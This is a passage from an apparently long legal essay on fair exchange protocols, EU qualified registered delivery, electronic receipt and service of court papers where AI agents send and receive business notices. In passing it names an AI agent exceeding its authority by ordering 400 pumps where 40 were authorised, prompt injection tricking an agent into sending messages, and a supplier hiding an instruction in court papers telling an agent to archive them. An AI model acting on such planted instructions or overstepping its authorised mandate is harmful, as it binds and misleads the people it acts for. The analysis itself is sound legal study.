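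*A fair protocol for signing contracts* (Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues, 1990) combined the two approaches. Its protocol makes it very likely that if one side can obtain the other's signature, the other side can obtain the first's. It needs a judge only in a dispute, and the judge doesn't have to keep records of earlier rulings.

### Thousands of exchanges between AI agents

The impossibility results also apply to AI agents, because the last-message argument depends on the messages exchanged, not on how fast or clever either side is. A greater volume of messages mainly changes the resources each protocol needs.

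Suppose AI agents exchange 10,000 notices a day, and one exchange in a hundred breaks down and needs help. The last column of the table shows what a recipient could gain by trying to cheat in every exchange, with p = 0.01 for the probabilistic protocol.

| Protocol | Messages between the parties | Contacts with the third party | Notices a cheat could read without a complete receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
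| Zhou–Gollmann | 20,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Optimistic, repaired | About 40,000 | About 100 | 0 |
| Probabilistic | About 2 million | 0 | About 100 |

Delay follows the same pattern. If a message and its reply take 50 milliseconds, the optimistic exchange finishes in a tenth of a second and the probabilistic one in five seconds on average. Cutting the risk of cheating to one in 10,000 would raise that average to more than eight minutes. Computation is minor by comparison. Asokan and colleagues' protocol for exchanging signatures needed a few kilobytes of data and a couple of thousand multiplications of large numbers, which was practical in the 1990s and is trivial now.

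The optimistic approach looks best for AI agents, but it keeps the third party's load light only if breakdowns are rare and spread out. Many AI agents may run on the same model or cloud service, so one outage could interrupt thousands of exchanges and send everyone on the other side to the third party at once. Ateniese, de Medeiros and Goodrich's *TRICERT* divides the third party's work among several servers, which eases the bottleneck and reduces the trust needed in each server. Sharing one third party among many users also creates a security problem. Dodis, Lee and Yum's *Optimistic Fair Exchange in a Multi-user Setting* shows that a scheme provably secure with one user can be broken when there are many, so a security proof for a single pair of AI agents isn't enough.

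Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, proved that in any fair, timely and optimistic protocol, a side that waits for the other before calling the third party gives the other an advantage, which is roughly the power to decide for a while whether the deal goes through. This matters little for a default notice, but if two AI agents are signing a contract for pumps, the one with the advantage can watch the market price and cancel if it moves against it. An AI agent can protect itself by calling the third party after a fraction of a second, but if all agents do that, the third party again has to handle most exchanges.

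Special hardware could take over some of this work. Torabi Dashti and Mauw report that exchanges between devices that both sides trust can need only three messages when nothing goes wrong. But the manufacturer and the supplier would then both have to trust the maker of the devices, which is itself a third party.

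## Registered delivery: how a provider proves sending and receipt

When a recipient won't sign for a message, the sender has to rely on the carrier's evidence. Under eIDAS, an electronic registered delivery service provides that evidence and protects the data against loss, theft, damage and unauthorised changes. The qualified form is usually abbreviated to QERDS.

### The route of the default notice

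Suppose the supplier uses provider A and the manufacturer uses provider B. The route below follows ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Infrastructures (ESI); Electronic Registered Delivery Services; Part 1* (2023), the draft of a European technical standard finalized in January 2024. It also includes the sealing and timestamping that eIDAS adds for qualified services.

1. The supplier logs in to provider A, which checked the supplier's identity when it opened the account.
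2. The supplier submits the notice and names the manufacturer as recipient. Provider A accepts the job or refuses it.
3. Provider A seals the notice, so that any later change is detectable, and adds a qualified timestamp.
4. Provider A looks up which provider serves the manufacturer, checks that it can trust provider B, and relays the notice.
5. Provider B may tell the manufacturer that a message is waiting and ask whether it will accept it. This notification need not reveal the sender or the contents.
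6. Provider B makes the notice available in the manufacturer's account. The standard calls this consignment.
7. The manufacturer logs in to provider B, and the notice passes from provider B's system to the manufacturer's. This is handover.
8. Provider B makes its evidence available to provider A, which can then confirm the outcome to the supplier.

Handover can also come first or replace consignment, for instance when provider B pushes messages straight into a customer's software. Each event has a name, and the provider that witnesses it issues the evidence:

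| Stage | Named events | What the evidence shows | Does the standard require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | SubmissionAcceptance, SubmissionRejection | Provider A took the notice on, or refused it | Yes |
| Relay | RelayAcceptance, RelayRejection, RelayFailure | Provider B accepted the notice from provider A, refused it, or could not be reached | Yes |
| Asking the recipient | NotificationForAcceptance, NotificationDelivered, NotificationForAcceptanceFailure | Provider B tried to notify the manufacturer, succeeded, or failed | Recommended |
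| The recipient's answer | ConsignmentAcceptance, ConsignmentRejection, AcceptanceRejectionExpiry | The manufacturer accepted, refused, or let the time run out | Recommended |
| Consignment | ContentConsignment, ContentConsignmentFailure | The notice was available in the manufacturer's account, or could not be | Yes |
| Telling the recipient it is there | ConsignmentNotification, ConsignmentNotificationFailure, NotificationAccessTracking | Provider B sent an alert, failed to send it, or recorded that the manufacturer opened it | Optional |
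| Handover | ContentHandover, ContentHandoverFailure | The notice reached the manufacturer's software, or did not | Only if there is no consignment evidence |
| Access | ContentAccessTracking | The manufacturer opened the notice | Optional |
| Contact with ordinary systems | RelayToNonERDS, RelayToNonERDSFailure, ReceivedFromNonERDS | The message went to, failed to reach, or came from a system outside registered delivery | Recommended |

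The last row matters if someone forwards an ordinary email into the system. The evidence then includes a warning not to trust the stated sender and sending time without further proof.

### Refusal, silence and the date of receipt

The supplier may choose a setting that determines how much the manufacturer can obstruct delivery. ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Infrastructures (ESI); Electronic Registered Delivery Services; Part 2* (2024) defines three modes. In basic mode, the notice goes into the manufacturer's account before the manufacturer has a chance to refuse it. In consented mode, the manufacturer must accept the notice before opening it. Consented signed mode also requires the manufacturer to sign an acknowledgement. Provider B must refuse the job if it doesn't support the chosen mode or if the manufacturer's settings rule that mode out.

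Basic mode looks best for bad news because provider B can issue its evidence without the manufacturer's help. In consented mode, the manufacturer's AI agent might decline the notice, and provider B would record a ConsignmentRejection with a code for an explicit refusal. If the agent does not respond within the period set by legislation, the provider's rules or the sender, provider B records an AcceptanceRejectionExpiry. Either way, the supplier gets a signed record of the refusal or silence, which it could not get from the fair exchange protocols. Whether refusing a notice has the same legal effect as receiving it depends on the law that governs the notice.

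In ISO/IEC 13888 terms, records of consignment and handover are evidence of transport. Only the consented signed mode also produces evidence of delivery.

Even a successful delivery can leave the date of receipt in doubt. Say provider B puts the notice in the manufacturer's account at 17:58 on Friday, and the AI agent collects it at 8:10 on Monday. ETSI lets each service define which event counts as successful delivery, but *Policy and security requirements for Electronic Registered Delivery Service Providers* (2019) requires the provider's terms to state the choice. If the manufacturer has 14 days to pay, those terms could affect whether a payment is late, so the supplier should read them before relying on the service.

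### What goes into the evidence and the archive

Every piece of evidence contains its own identifier, the event and its time, the provider's details and policy, identifiers for the sender, recipient and message, and information about the content, which can include a hash of each part. The provider signs each piece separately, so the supplier can give a judge one record without the rest of the file. ETSI requires the certificates and revocation data for each signature to be openly available, so anyone can check it.

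The evidence can also identify a delegate, someone who acted for the sender or the recipient. Separate codes record that a notice went to the recipient's delegate instead of the recipient.

Afterwards, the provider must archive its identity checks, login data, operating logs and timestamps, along with the means to prove that nobody altered the notice in transit. It must keep the relevant evidence for the period set by national law, counted from the date of sending. It need not keep the notice itself, because the ETSI policy standard accepts a reference to the full content or a hash of it. ENISA's *Security guidelines on the appropriate use of qualified electronic registered delivery services* (2016), a user guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, likewise treats message storage as a separate service.

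The supplier therefore has to keep its own exact copy. Without one, it can prove that the manufacturer received a file with a certain hash but not what the file said, much as a postal receipt doesn't prove what was in the envelope. A similar problem arises if a provider converts a Word document to a PDF, because the two files have different hashes. For this reason, eIDAS requires a qualified service to tell both sides about any change it makes.

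### What Articles 43 and 44 add

Under Article 43(1), a court may not reject data sent through any registered delivery service solely because the data are electronic or the service is not qualified. The court can still find the evidence weak, and the supplier may have to show that the provider's systems and clock were reliable.

Article 43(2) goes much further for qualified services. The European Union grants them four presumptions:

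- the data are intact;
- the identified sender sent them;
- the identified addressee received them;
- the dates and times of sending and receipt are accurate.

The manufacturer would need to prove something like an error by provider B to rebut the presumption that it received the default notice. For example, provider B might have opened an account in the manufacturer's name for an impostor. The manufacturer could also argue that it never "received" a notice it did not collect. Article 43 does not define receipt, so consignment alone supports the presumption less securely than handover does.

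A service must meet the conditions in Article 44 to gain these advantages. One or more qualified providers must run it, identifying the sender with a high level of confidence and the addressee before delivery. A provider's advanced signature or seal must protect the sending and receiving, and qualified timestamps must record the times of sending, receipt and any change to the data. When two providers share the service, both must meet every condition, so the supplier can't count on the presumptions if provider A is qualified and provider B is not. The United Kingdom kept these rules after Brexit, apart from the provision that let the European Commission set standards.

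The provider is also supervised. According to ENISA, it must pass an outside audit and get approval from a national authority before it starts, then submit a new audit every two years. It is liable for damage it causes its customers through negligence. The supplier therefore has better reasons to trust the third party than it did under the fair exchange protocols, most of which are designed on the assumption that the third party is honest.

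The presumptions cover only the transmission. As with a qualified seal, the manufacturer can accept them all and still dispute its AI agent's authority to order 400 pumps. The phrase "the sending of that data by the identified sender" concerns only who sent the data, so the supplier would be stretching it too far by arguing that it implies authority to send.

Receipt doesn't imply understanding either. ENISA points out that a sender can't force a busy recipient to read a message, just as the post office can't force anyone to collect a letter. If the default notice says that payment is 30 days late, the service proves only that the supplier said so, not that it's true. The provider may not even be able to read the notice, because the two companies can encrypt it between themselves.

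Article 43 does not say that qualified delivery is legally equivalent to registered post, although *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation*, from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes it that way. Article 25, by contrast, expressly equates a qualified signature with a handwritten one. Where a contract or statute requires a registered letter, the supplier should check whether the electronic version meets the requirement.

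### The 2025 rules for qualified services

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1944* (2025), in force since October 2025, sets out the detailed requirements by tightening ETSI's 2019 policy standard. A provider that follows the tightened standard benefits from a different kind of presumption, under which the supervisory authority assumes that the service meets Article 44. Following the standard is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance in another way.

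ETSI had offered the same identification methods for senders and recipients. The Commission separated them and made the recipient's stricter:

| | Sender | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check in person | Accepted | Accepted |
| Identity check by electronic ID | The European Digital Identity Wallet (an identity app that each member state must provide), or an official ID at the "substantial" level issued after a check in person | The same wallet, or an official ID at the "high" level |
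| Identity check by certificate | One for an advanced signature or seal, issued under ETSI's Normalised Certificate Policy | One for a qualified signature or seal |
| Other identity checks | An accredited auditor must confirm a high level of confidence | An accredited auditor must confirm a very high level of confidence |
| Later logins | Two-factor login, the wallet or an official ID, a certificate-based connection, a digital signature, or other means that an auditor confirms | Multi-factor login, the wallet or an official ID, a qualified certificate, or other means that an auditor confirms, provided that confidence in the recipient's identity is very high |

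The text is inconsistent about other checks on senders, first requiring "very high" confidence and then having the auditor confirm only "high". The general pattern is still clear and follows Article 44, which requires the service to identify the sender with a high level of confidence but simply to identify the addressee. There is probably also a practical reason. If provider B mistakes an impostor for the manufacturer, a stranger reads the notice, and the real manufacturer may face a deadline it doesn't know about.

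The Commission also turned several of ETSI's options into duties. Under the 2019 standard, a provider *may* generate evidence about the named events, *should* archive it, and *may* follow ETSI's specification for its contents. All three are now "shall". This arguably makes evidence of refusal and expiry compulsory whenever those events occur. But the new duty refers to the same part of the ETSI standard that only recommends such evidence, so a provider could read the evidence as still optional. A supplier that cares about refusals can ask the provider which events it records.

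Another set of requirements protects the provider's signing key. Anyone who stole it could forge receipts for every customer, so the key must stay inside a certified device. The device needs a rating of at least EAL 4 under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products, or under the EU's own version. Until the end of 2030, level 3 of the American standard FIPS 140-3 also qualifies. The provider must scan its network for weaknesses every quarter and commission a simulated attack at least once a year.

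The regulation lists six ETSI documents for links between providers. They cover the overall design, the contents of messages and evidence, the file formats, and the technical rules for carrying messages, exchanging evidence and discovering what another provider can do. However, the consolidated text of eIDAS published by Osborne Clarke says only that providers "may agree" to connect their services. If providers A and B have no such agreement, the supplier may need an account with provider B to reach the manufacturer. A manufacturer with no account anywhere cannot be reached, and ETSI has a code for an unregistered recipient.

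### Sending without a human

The European Commission gives an example of a permitted login method that suits AI agents well. A sender can use an approved login once to register a certificate, and its software can use that certificate from then on. The certificate can be for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Normally only the website proves its identity, but in mutual TLS the connecting computer also does so, by showing that it holds the private key for its certificate.

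For the pump order, the arrangement would work like this:

1. A representative of the manufacturer proves the company's identity to the provider and opens an account in its name.
2. The representative logs in with two factors and registers a certificate for the computer that runs the purchasing agent.
3. The computer connects with that certificate whenever the agent has an order to send. No human logs in.

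The example also allows a seal certificate. In that case, the software writes a short statement of who is connecting, seals it, and uses it to log in to the provider. An accredited auditor must confirm that the certificate is soundly linked to the verified sender. The Commission adds that senders may use "delegated third-party services", which could cover a manufacturer whose AI agent runs on an outside company's servers.

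An AI agent could already send through a qualified service in its owner's name. The regulation doesn't mention AI, and its drafters may have had invoicing software in mind, but the provider checks the connection, not how the software composed the message. ETSI expressly expects business applications to use these services with or without a human user.

Legally, the manufacturer would be the sender. eIDAS defines a user of trust services as a natural or legal person, and the 2019 policy standard assumes that senders and recipients are too. ETSI's later framework says that a system or service could in principle be a sender or recipient, but its definitions still mention only natural and legal persons. Its companion standard allows identity details for applications but does not specify what they should be.

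The evidence identifies a company that the supplier can sue, but the manufacturer may run 50 AI agents behind one certificate and be unable to tell from the evidence which one placed the order. Giving each agent its own certificate would help. If the provider supports delegation, the field for the sender's delegate could also hold an identifier for each agent.

Automated sending also makes the registered key valuable to a thief. A court will presume that messages sent with the stolen key came from the manufacturer, which then has to prove the theft. The Commission requires a certified device for the provider's key, but its annex has no matching rule for the key on a customer's computer. The customer's key therefore needs the same protection from prompt injection as a signing key. If an attacker only tricks the agent into sending a message, the presumption is correct, because the message did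 come from the manufacturer's system.

### Receiving without a human

The rules are less clear about automated receipt. The Commission repeats the certificate example in its rules for recipients, but the text still refers to "automated sending" and "identified senders", apparently because someone copied the paragraph without adapting it. Read literally, the example does not cover a computer that collects messages. But it would then serve no purpose in a list of ways to authenticate recipients, so the better reading is that a recipient may register a certificate for automated collection.

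Even on that reading, the login must give very high confidence in the recipient's identity, and an auditor may doubt that a key in an ordinary file does so. Under the 2019 standard, both senders and recipients could use a simple single-factor login after their machines had set up a certificate-based connection. The 2025 version allows this only for senders. A manufacturer should therefore expect to need stronger protection for the key if its AI agent will collect notices than if it will only send them.

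If the auditor is satisfied, provider B can hand the default notice to the agent and issue a ContentHandover record, which would look the same if a director had downloaded the notice. The supplier benefits from the presumption of receipt either way, while the manufacturer bears the risk that its agent files the notice without telling anyone.

The supplier might prefer a human reader. One of ETSI's delivery settings lets a sender require that the provider not deliver to a delegate, but it works only if provider B knows that a delegate is collecting the message. If an AI agent logs in with the manufacturer's own certificate, provider B cannot distinguish it from the manufacturer.

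## When a message counts as received, and how court papers are served

A business notice usually takes effect once it reaches a place where the recipient could read it, even if no human has done so. Court papers are subject to stricter rules, because a defendant who never learns of a claim can lose the case by default.

### Post, telex and email

In English and American law, an acceptance sent by post generally takes effect when the sender posts it. Suppose the supplier posts its acceptance of the pump order on Monday, the manufacturer emails on Tuesday to withdraw the order, and the letter arrives on Wednesday. The withdrawal comes too late because the parties have had a contract since Monday. English courts established this postal rule in Adams v Lindsell in 1818 and later applied it to a letter that never arrived. The rule covers only acceptances, so a withdrawal or a default notice generally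 has to arrive. Anyone making an offer can also avoid the rule by requiring the acceptance to reach them.

English judges did not extend the postal rule to telephone and telex, because the sender usually finds out at once if the message fails to get through. Lawyers generally treat email the same way, although an email can land in a spam folder without the sender knowing.

A message can also count as received before anyone reads it. In The Brimnes (English Court of Appeal, 1974), a shipowner sent a telex withdrawing a ship from the company that had hired it. The telex reached the company's office during business hours, but nobody read it until the next morning. The court held that the withdrawal took effect when the telex arrived.

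### A notice in the AI agent's inbox

Three texts define electronic receipt more precisely: the model law on electronic commerce, which UNCITRAL (1999) published with a guide for legislators; section 15 of UETA, the American model statute; and Article 10 of the 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts. The convention applies only where states have joined it. All three texts let the parties agree on different rules.

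| Text | Receipt at an address the recipient designated | Receipt at another of the recipient's addresses |
|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL model law, Article 15 | When the message enters that system | When the recipient retrieves it, or on entry if the recipient designated no address at all |
| UETA, section 15 | When the message enters the system, if the recipient can retrieve it and the system can process it | The same, if the recipient uses that address for messages of this type |
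| 2005 convention, Article 10 | When the recipient can retrieve it, which the convention presumes is when it reaches the address | When the recipient can retrieve it and knows that it was sent there |

A message "enters" a system once it is available for processing there. UNCITRAL deliberately did not address whether the recipient can understand the message, since a paper letter can also arrive without its addressee understanding it. Under the Arizona Legislature's *44-7015. Time and place of sending and receipt*, the state's version of UETA section 15, a record is received "even if no individual is aware of its receipt".

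Suppose the default notice enters the AI agent's mailbox at 17:58 on Friday, the agent opens it at 17:59, and a purchasing manager finds it on Wednesday. If the contract names that mailbox for notices, the notice arrived at 17:58 on Friday under all three texts, even though no human saw it until Wednesday.

If the contract names a different address, the date of receipt is disputable. Under the model law, the notice counts as received when the manufacturer retrieves it. The supplier would say that the AI agent did this at 17:59, because the agent is part of the manufacturer's system. The manufacturer could reply that if automatic collection counts as retrieval, the special rule for undesignated addresses protects hardly anyone who uses software to collect mail. Under the 2005 convention, the manufacturer must also know that the notice was sent there. It is harder to argue that a company knows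 something because its software processed a text, so Wednesday is the safer date. Under UETA, the date depends on how the manufacturer uses the mailbox. A default notice is more like a complaint about late payment than a delivery update, so it matters whether the agent handles such complaints as well as delivery updates.

If the contract names no address, the notice again counts as received at 17:58 on Friday under the model law. According to UNCITRAL's guide, an email address printed on a letterhead does not count as a designation. The manufacturer can avoid most of this uncertainty by naming a mailbox that humans check, and the supplier can do so by sending the notice to both addresses.

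Under Article 14 of the model law, a recipient can acknowledge a message through an automated reply or through conduct, such as shipping the goods. The acknowledgement creates a presumption that the message arrived, but not that the text received matches the text sent. It also doesn't signify agreement, so acknowledging an offer is not the same as accepting it. Acknowledgement and agreement are easy to keep separate when software sends a fixed receipt, but an AI agent might write "Thanks, we'll sort out the payment", which a supplier could present as an admission of the debt.

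The supplier should ask for an acknowledgement but not make the notice conditional on receiving one. The model law treats a conditional notice as never sent until the acknowledgement arrives, so the manufacturer could block the notice by staying silent.

Under the model law, a message is not even dispatched if the recipient's system is out of order or does not accept it, as when a fax machine is always busy. UNCITRAL thought it too burdensome to make recipients keep their systems working at all times. An AI agent that rejects a supplier's emails before they enter the mailbox might therefore prevent a notice from arriving, but an agent that deletes them a second after they enter would not.

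### What service of process has to achieve

If the manufacturer still refuses to pay, the supplier may sue. The manufacturer must then be notified of the claim, through service of process, in time to respond. In English and American law, service is also normally the step that gives the court power over the defendant.

The leading American decision on notice is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co* (1950). A New York trust company had invested the assets of many small trusts in a common fund and asked a court to approve its accounts. The approval would bind everyone with an interest in the fund, but the beneficiaries' only notice of the request was a newspaper announcement. The Supreme Court found this insufficient for people whose addresses the company had on file, because the company could have written to them by ordinary mail. It held that the Constitution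 requires notice "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" of the case and give them a chance to object. An announcement was enough for beneficiaries who could not reasonably be traced.

This test depends on how likely the method is to reach the recipient, so a good method can satisfy it even if the papers never arrive. A method known to be unreliable can fail it, as happened in Greene v. Lindsey (1982). Officials in Kentucky had posted eviction papers on tenants' doors, although process servers knew that children sometimes tore them down. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the tenants had not received adequate notice before losing their homes.

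Russell-Cooke's *Service by non-fungible token (NFT)* lists the methods of service under English procedure: personal service, first-class post, leaving the papers at a place the rules specify, and fax or other electronic means. Harbottle & Lewis' *Service of Court documents via NFTs* explains that email service is normally valid only if the recipient has confirmed that it will accept service that way. Personal service on a company means leaving the papers with someone in a senior position. If there is a good reason, a court can authorise service by another method or at another place, which lawyers used to call substituted service.

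English rules also set the date of service by calculation, which is called deemed service. If the supplier posts the claim form to the right address on Monday, the court treats it as served on Wednesday, the second business day after posting, even if nobody at the manufacturer has opened it.

A defendant that does not respond in time risks a default judgment, which the claimant can obtain without a trial. An English court must set the judgment aside if it was entered before the time to respond had run out, and invalid service means that time never started. If service was valid, the court may still set the judgment aside when the defendant shows a real prospect of winning or another good reason to reopen the case, and it considers how quickly the defendant applied. American federal courts similarly treat a judgment without valid service as void, but if service was valid, they may refuse to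 reopen a judgment that resulted from the defendant's carelessness.

### Service by email and by blockchain token

The Ninth Circuit's *Rio Properties, Inc. v. Rio Intern. Interlink* (2002) was the first federal appeals decision to approve service by email on a foreign defendant. A Las Vegas casino was suing a Costa Rican betting business over the name "Rio". The business had registered its website with a Miami address that housed only a courier, which had no authority to accept service but passed the papers on. A Los Angeles lawyer then called the casino to ask for a more legible copy of the complaint, but declined to accept service. An investigator found no street address in Costa Rica but learned that the business preferred to be contacted by email.

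The trial court allowed the casino to serve the papers by posting them to the courier and the lawyer and emailing them to the business. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit held that Rule 4(f)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs court-ordered service abroad, requires only that a court direct the method and that no international agreement prohibit it. The casino did not have to try every other method first. Email also satisfied the Mullane test, because the business had set itself up so that email was the most likely way to reach it.

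The judges acknowledged that email has limitations, such as that it is hard to confirm anyone opened a message. The federal court for the District of Connecticut later stressed that Rio Properties does not make email service proper in every case, and that a court must weigh email's limitations against its benefits.

English courts have gone further with defendants they cannot identify. Fabrizio D'Aloia believed he was dealing with a business linked to TD Ameritrade, a regulated American firm. According to William Fry's *Air Drop*, he deposited 2.1 million USDT and 230,000 USD Coin (cryptocurrencies pegged to the dollar) in digital wallets. When he tried to withdraw money, the other side blocked his account. In June 2022, Mr Justice Trower let him serve court papers by sending a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique digital item recorded on a blockchain, to the wallets involved. This was the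 second such order in the world, according to CMS's *English High Court permits service of court proceedings by NFT*.

The judge reasoned that the token would make whoever was behind the scheme more likely to learn of the case. But Dechert's *The English court permits service of proceedings by NFT* notes that he allowed it only alongside email. He also left the defendants free to argue later that the court had no power to make the order, according to Kennedys' *English Court allows service of proceedings by blockchain technology*.

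The High Court's *Lavinia Deborah Osbourne v Persons Unknown Category A & Ors* (2023) shows how token service works. Someone had taken two digital artworks worth £3,000 to £5,000 from Osbourne's wallet. Her investigator turned the first page of a covering letter into tokens and sent them to three wallets on 20 September 2022. The page linked to a website with the court documents. By the hearing on 10 October, nobody controlling the wallets had replied. The judge still authorised token service of further papers because no conventional method was available, and did not require email for the unidentified wallet holders. For wallets that already had a token, Osbourne's lawyers only had to add the new documents to the website.

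The blockchain proves that a token reached a wallet, but not that anyone noticed it. In an earlier case against an unnamed defendant, a New York court treated sending a token to a wallet as service on whoever controlled it, according to Bird & Bird's *The UK High Court permits service of legal proceedings via an NFT*. Similar orders could also help in cases against an unknown person who operates an AI agent, but the claimant would first need a judge's permission.

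### Electronic service inside the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2020/1784* (2020) allows direct electronic service on a person with a known address in another member state if the method is also available for domestic cases in the country where the court sits. Article 19 offers two routes, and an amendment will add a third, through an official European electronic access point.

| Route | What the addressee must agree to first | Proof of receipt | Can silence defeat it? |
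|---|---|---|---|
| QERDS, the qualified form of registered delivery | Electronic service of documents in legal proceedings | The provider's evidence | Not if the provider can record receipt without the addressee's help |
| Ordinary email | Use of one specified email address in those proceedings | The addressee's dated acknowledgement | Yes |
| Electronic access point (not yet available) | Use of the access point in those proceedings | The addressee's dated acknowledgement, which also sets the date of service | Yes |

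Every route requires the recipient's express consent before service. A manufacturer that opens a registered delivery account for purchase orders has not agreed to receive claim forms through it. For QERDS, the consent can be general, so the manufacturer could agree once to electronic service in all future proceedings. Consent to service by email must go to the court or the party responsible for service. A member state whose own law has stricter conditions for service by email, or does not allow it, may set additional conditions for accepting it.

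The access point comes from the EU's 2023 regulation on digital justice. The new Article 19a, reproduced in *Today the EU Digitalisation Regulation has been published* (2023), will apply about two years after the European Commission's technical rules enter into force. Those rules were due by 17 January 2026, so the article should apply from early 2028 if the Commission met that deadline. The authorities that pass court papers between member states have had to use a shared IT system since 1 May 2025, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *Online forms concerning Regulation No. 2020/1784*.

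The email route has the same weakness as the fair exchange protocols, because a defendant can agree to email and then not acknowledge the claim form. QERDS is much more useful against an uncooperative defendant, but only if the defendant consented earlier. The supplier could ask for that consent in the purchase contract, before any dispute arises.

### Service in other countries

Many cross-border cases outside the EU system fall under the Hague Service Convention of 1965. Each member country has a central authority that receives requests from abroad and arranges service locally. The convention also permits other routes, including "postal channels" if the receiving country has not objected. Between EU countries, Regulation 2020/1784 prevails over the convention.

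American courts had long disagreed about whether the convention allows service by email. In December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ruled in Smart Study that it prohibits serving Chinese defendants that way, as TLB's *Second Circuit Holds Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service on Chinese Defendants* describes. The Korean company behind the song "Baby Shark" had accused 58 Chinese companies of selling counterfeits and served them by email. The trial judge entered default judgment against 49 whose physical addresses were unknown, because the convention does not apply to them. He refused it against two whose addresses were known, and the appeals court upheld that refusal.

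The appeals court read the convention as allowing only the methods of service it lists. Email isn't one of them unless it counts as a postal channel, and China has objected to postal channels. The court reasoned that claimants could bypass the convention's system if they could use any method it doesn't mention.

IPWatchdog's *What the Second Circuit Got Wrong About Rule 4(f)* (2026), an article sponsored by a law firm, objects that the court read into the American rule a hierarchy that it does not contain. This misses the court's main ground, that Rule 4(f)(3) itself excludes methods prohibited by an international agreement. A stronger objection is that a 1965 treaty may not prohibit email just by not mentioning it. TLB, whose author filed a brief supporting the trial judge's view earlier in the case, replies that the treaty's negotiating history and its member states' later statements also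 support a closed list of methods.

In May 2026 the Seventh Circuit reached the same conclusion in Kangol. The trial court had entered default judgment against a Chinese seller served by email and refused to set it aside. The appeals court reversed that refusal and told the trial court to decide whether the convention applied. TLB's *Seventh Circuit Limits Email Service on Foreign Defendants* lists an unpublished 2024 Third Circuit decision as agreeing. Rio Properties is consistent with these rulings because Costa Rica had not joined the convention in 2002.

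Trial courts still allow service by email in some cases. Reed Smith's *After Smart Study* (2026) reports that a Florida court allowed it after China's central authority replied that the address a defendant had given did not exist. A court in Washington State refused email service to claimants who had the defendants' addresses and wanted to avoid cost and delay. In New York, a judge upheld email service on a Mexican company because the orders sought were urgent and temporary.

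Under these rulings, if an American supplier cannot discover who operates an AI agent or where, the convention does not apply, and a court may allow service through the agent's email address. Once the supplier has the operator's physical address in China, that option is largely unavailable. A public register that gives an address for service would therefore make operators easier to find but could make serving them slower.

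### Can an AI agent accept service?

An AI agent may well be able to recognise a claim form and pass it on, but it does not fit the existing categories of people who can accept court papers for a company. The American federal rules list officers, managing or general agents, and other agents authorised to receive service, and by "agents" they mean legal agents. The English rule requires someone in a senior position. EU rules also require a human when papers are served by post on an individual at home and someone else accepts them. Under a recital in Regulation 2020/1784, the postal service can hand the papers to an adult who lives or works in the addressee's household and is able and willing to accept them.

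A company can still let an AI agent monitor an address where the company has validly agreed to accept service. The papers are then served at that address, and the agent only checks the company's post. The supplier needs to prove that the company consented to the address, but not that the software had any power to accept service.

Without such consent, papers that reach the right people may still not be validly served. In Rio Properties, the courier forwarded the complaint, and the defendant's lawyer read at least part of it, yet the casino still needed a court order. By analogy, an AI agent that forwards a claim form to the manufacturer's legal department informs the manufacturer of the case but does not cure a defect in service.

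An AI agent might also reply "We accept service". The supplier should not rely on this, because permission to buy pumps does not obviously include permission to accept court papers, and even the lawyer in Rio Properties declined to accept them. The same doubt applies if the agent ticks a box consenting to electronic service under Article 19.

Whether an emailed acknowledgement counts is less clear. Suppose a director validly consents to service at an email address that the AI agent manages, and the agent automatically answers the claim form. A recital to the regulation lets an addressee confirm receipt by returning an email from the address it supplied. The agent's reply fits those words if it gives the date of receipt. The manufacturer could object that Article 19 requires the addressee itself to confirm. The supplier has the better argument, because the manufacturer chose both the address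 and the software that answers it, but the regulation doesn't mention automated replies.

### Papers that the AI agent discards or misreads

If the AI agent files the default notice under "supplier newsletters", the notice has still arrived. The same is true of a validly served claim form. The manufacturer would have to ask the court to set aside any default judgment, and whether the court agrees may depend on whose fault the mistake was.

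Under Article 22 of Regulation 2020/1784, a judge can allow a late appeal if the defendant, "without any fault", did not learn of the papers in time and has an arguable defence. The manufacturer could argue that no human there knew about the claim, but it put the AI agent in charge of the mailbox and could have told it to pass anything from a court to a human. A company whose clerk lost the papers would struggle to show that it was not at fault, and a court may well treat an AI agent's mistake the same way. The manufacturer's case would be stronger if the agent had handled legal mail properly for a year and then failed after an update that the manufacturer had no reason to distrust.

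The sender's conduct can also matter. Suppose the AI agent answers a claim form with "I cannot process legal documents. Please write to our registered office." In Jones v. Flowers (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when a letter warning of a tax sale came back unclaimed, the state had to take any further reasonable steps available to notify the owner before selling the house. An American court could apply the same reasoning to a supplier that ignored the agent's reply. A supplier that hid an instruction in the papers telling the agent to archive them would be in an even weaker position, because that notice would not be "reasonably calculated" to inform the manufacturer.

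AI agents may also weaken an existing protection against papers in a foreign language. Under the EU regulation, a defendant has two weeks to refuse papers that are neither in a language it understands nor in an official language of the place of service. Suppose a Polish supplier serves a claim form in Polish on a manufacturer in Spain whose staff don't understand the language. The manufacturer can refuse the form and wait for a translation. But the court may then look at documents the manufacturer has written in Polish, and its AI agent may have sent the supplier hundreds of fluent Polish emails. The manufacturer would have to explain that its staff don't understand Polish and its software wrote the emails. The supplier would answer that the same software could have translated the claim form.

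## Who is bound by what an AI agent does

Suppose the supplier has proved that the order came from the manufacturer's system and has served its claim form properly. The manufacturer still has its original defence, that it authorised 40 pumps and its AI agent ordered 400. American statutes and a United Nations model law would both treat the order as the manufacturer's own. Whether the manufacturer can get out of it is mostly left to ordinary contract law, and lawyers disagree about whether agency law should also apply.

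### The American statutes

Under Section 14 of UETA, a contract can exist even if no human took part in making it. Ohio's version, reproduced in the legal database Trellis, allows the parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. Software can also make a contract with a human who has reason to know that an action, such as clicking a button, will complete the deal.

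Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which the supplier can prove by any means. This seems circular, because the manufacturer denies that the order for 400 was its act. But under the official comments, an electronic agent is a tool with no will of its own, so whoever employs it is generally responsible for the results. In 1999, the drafters anticipated software that could learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

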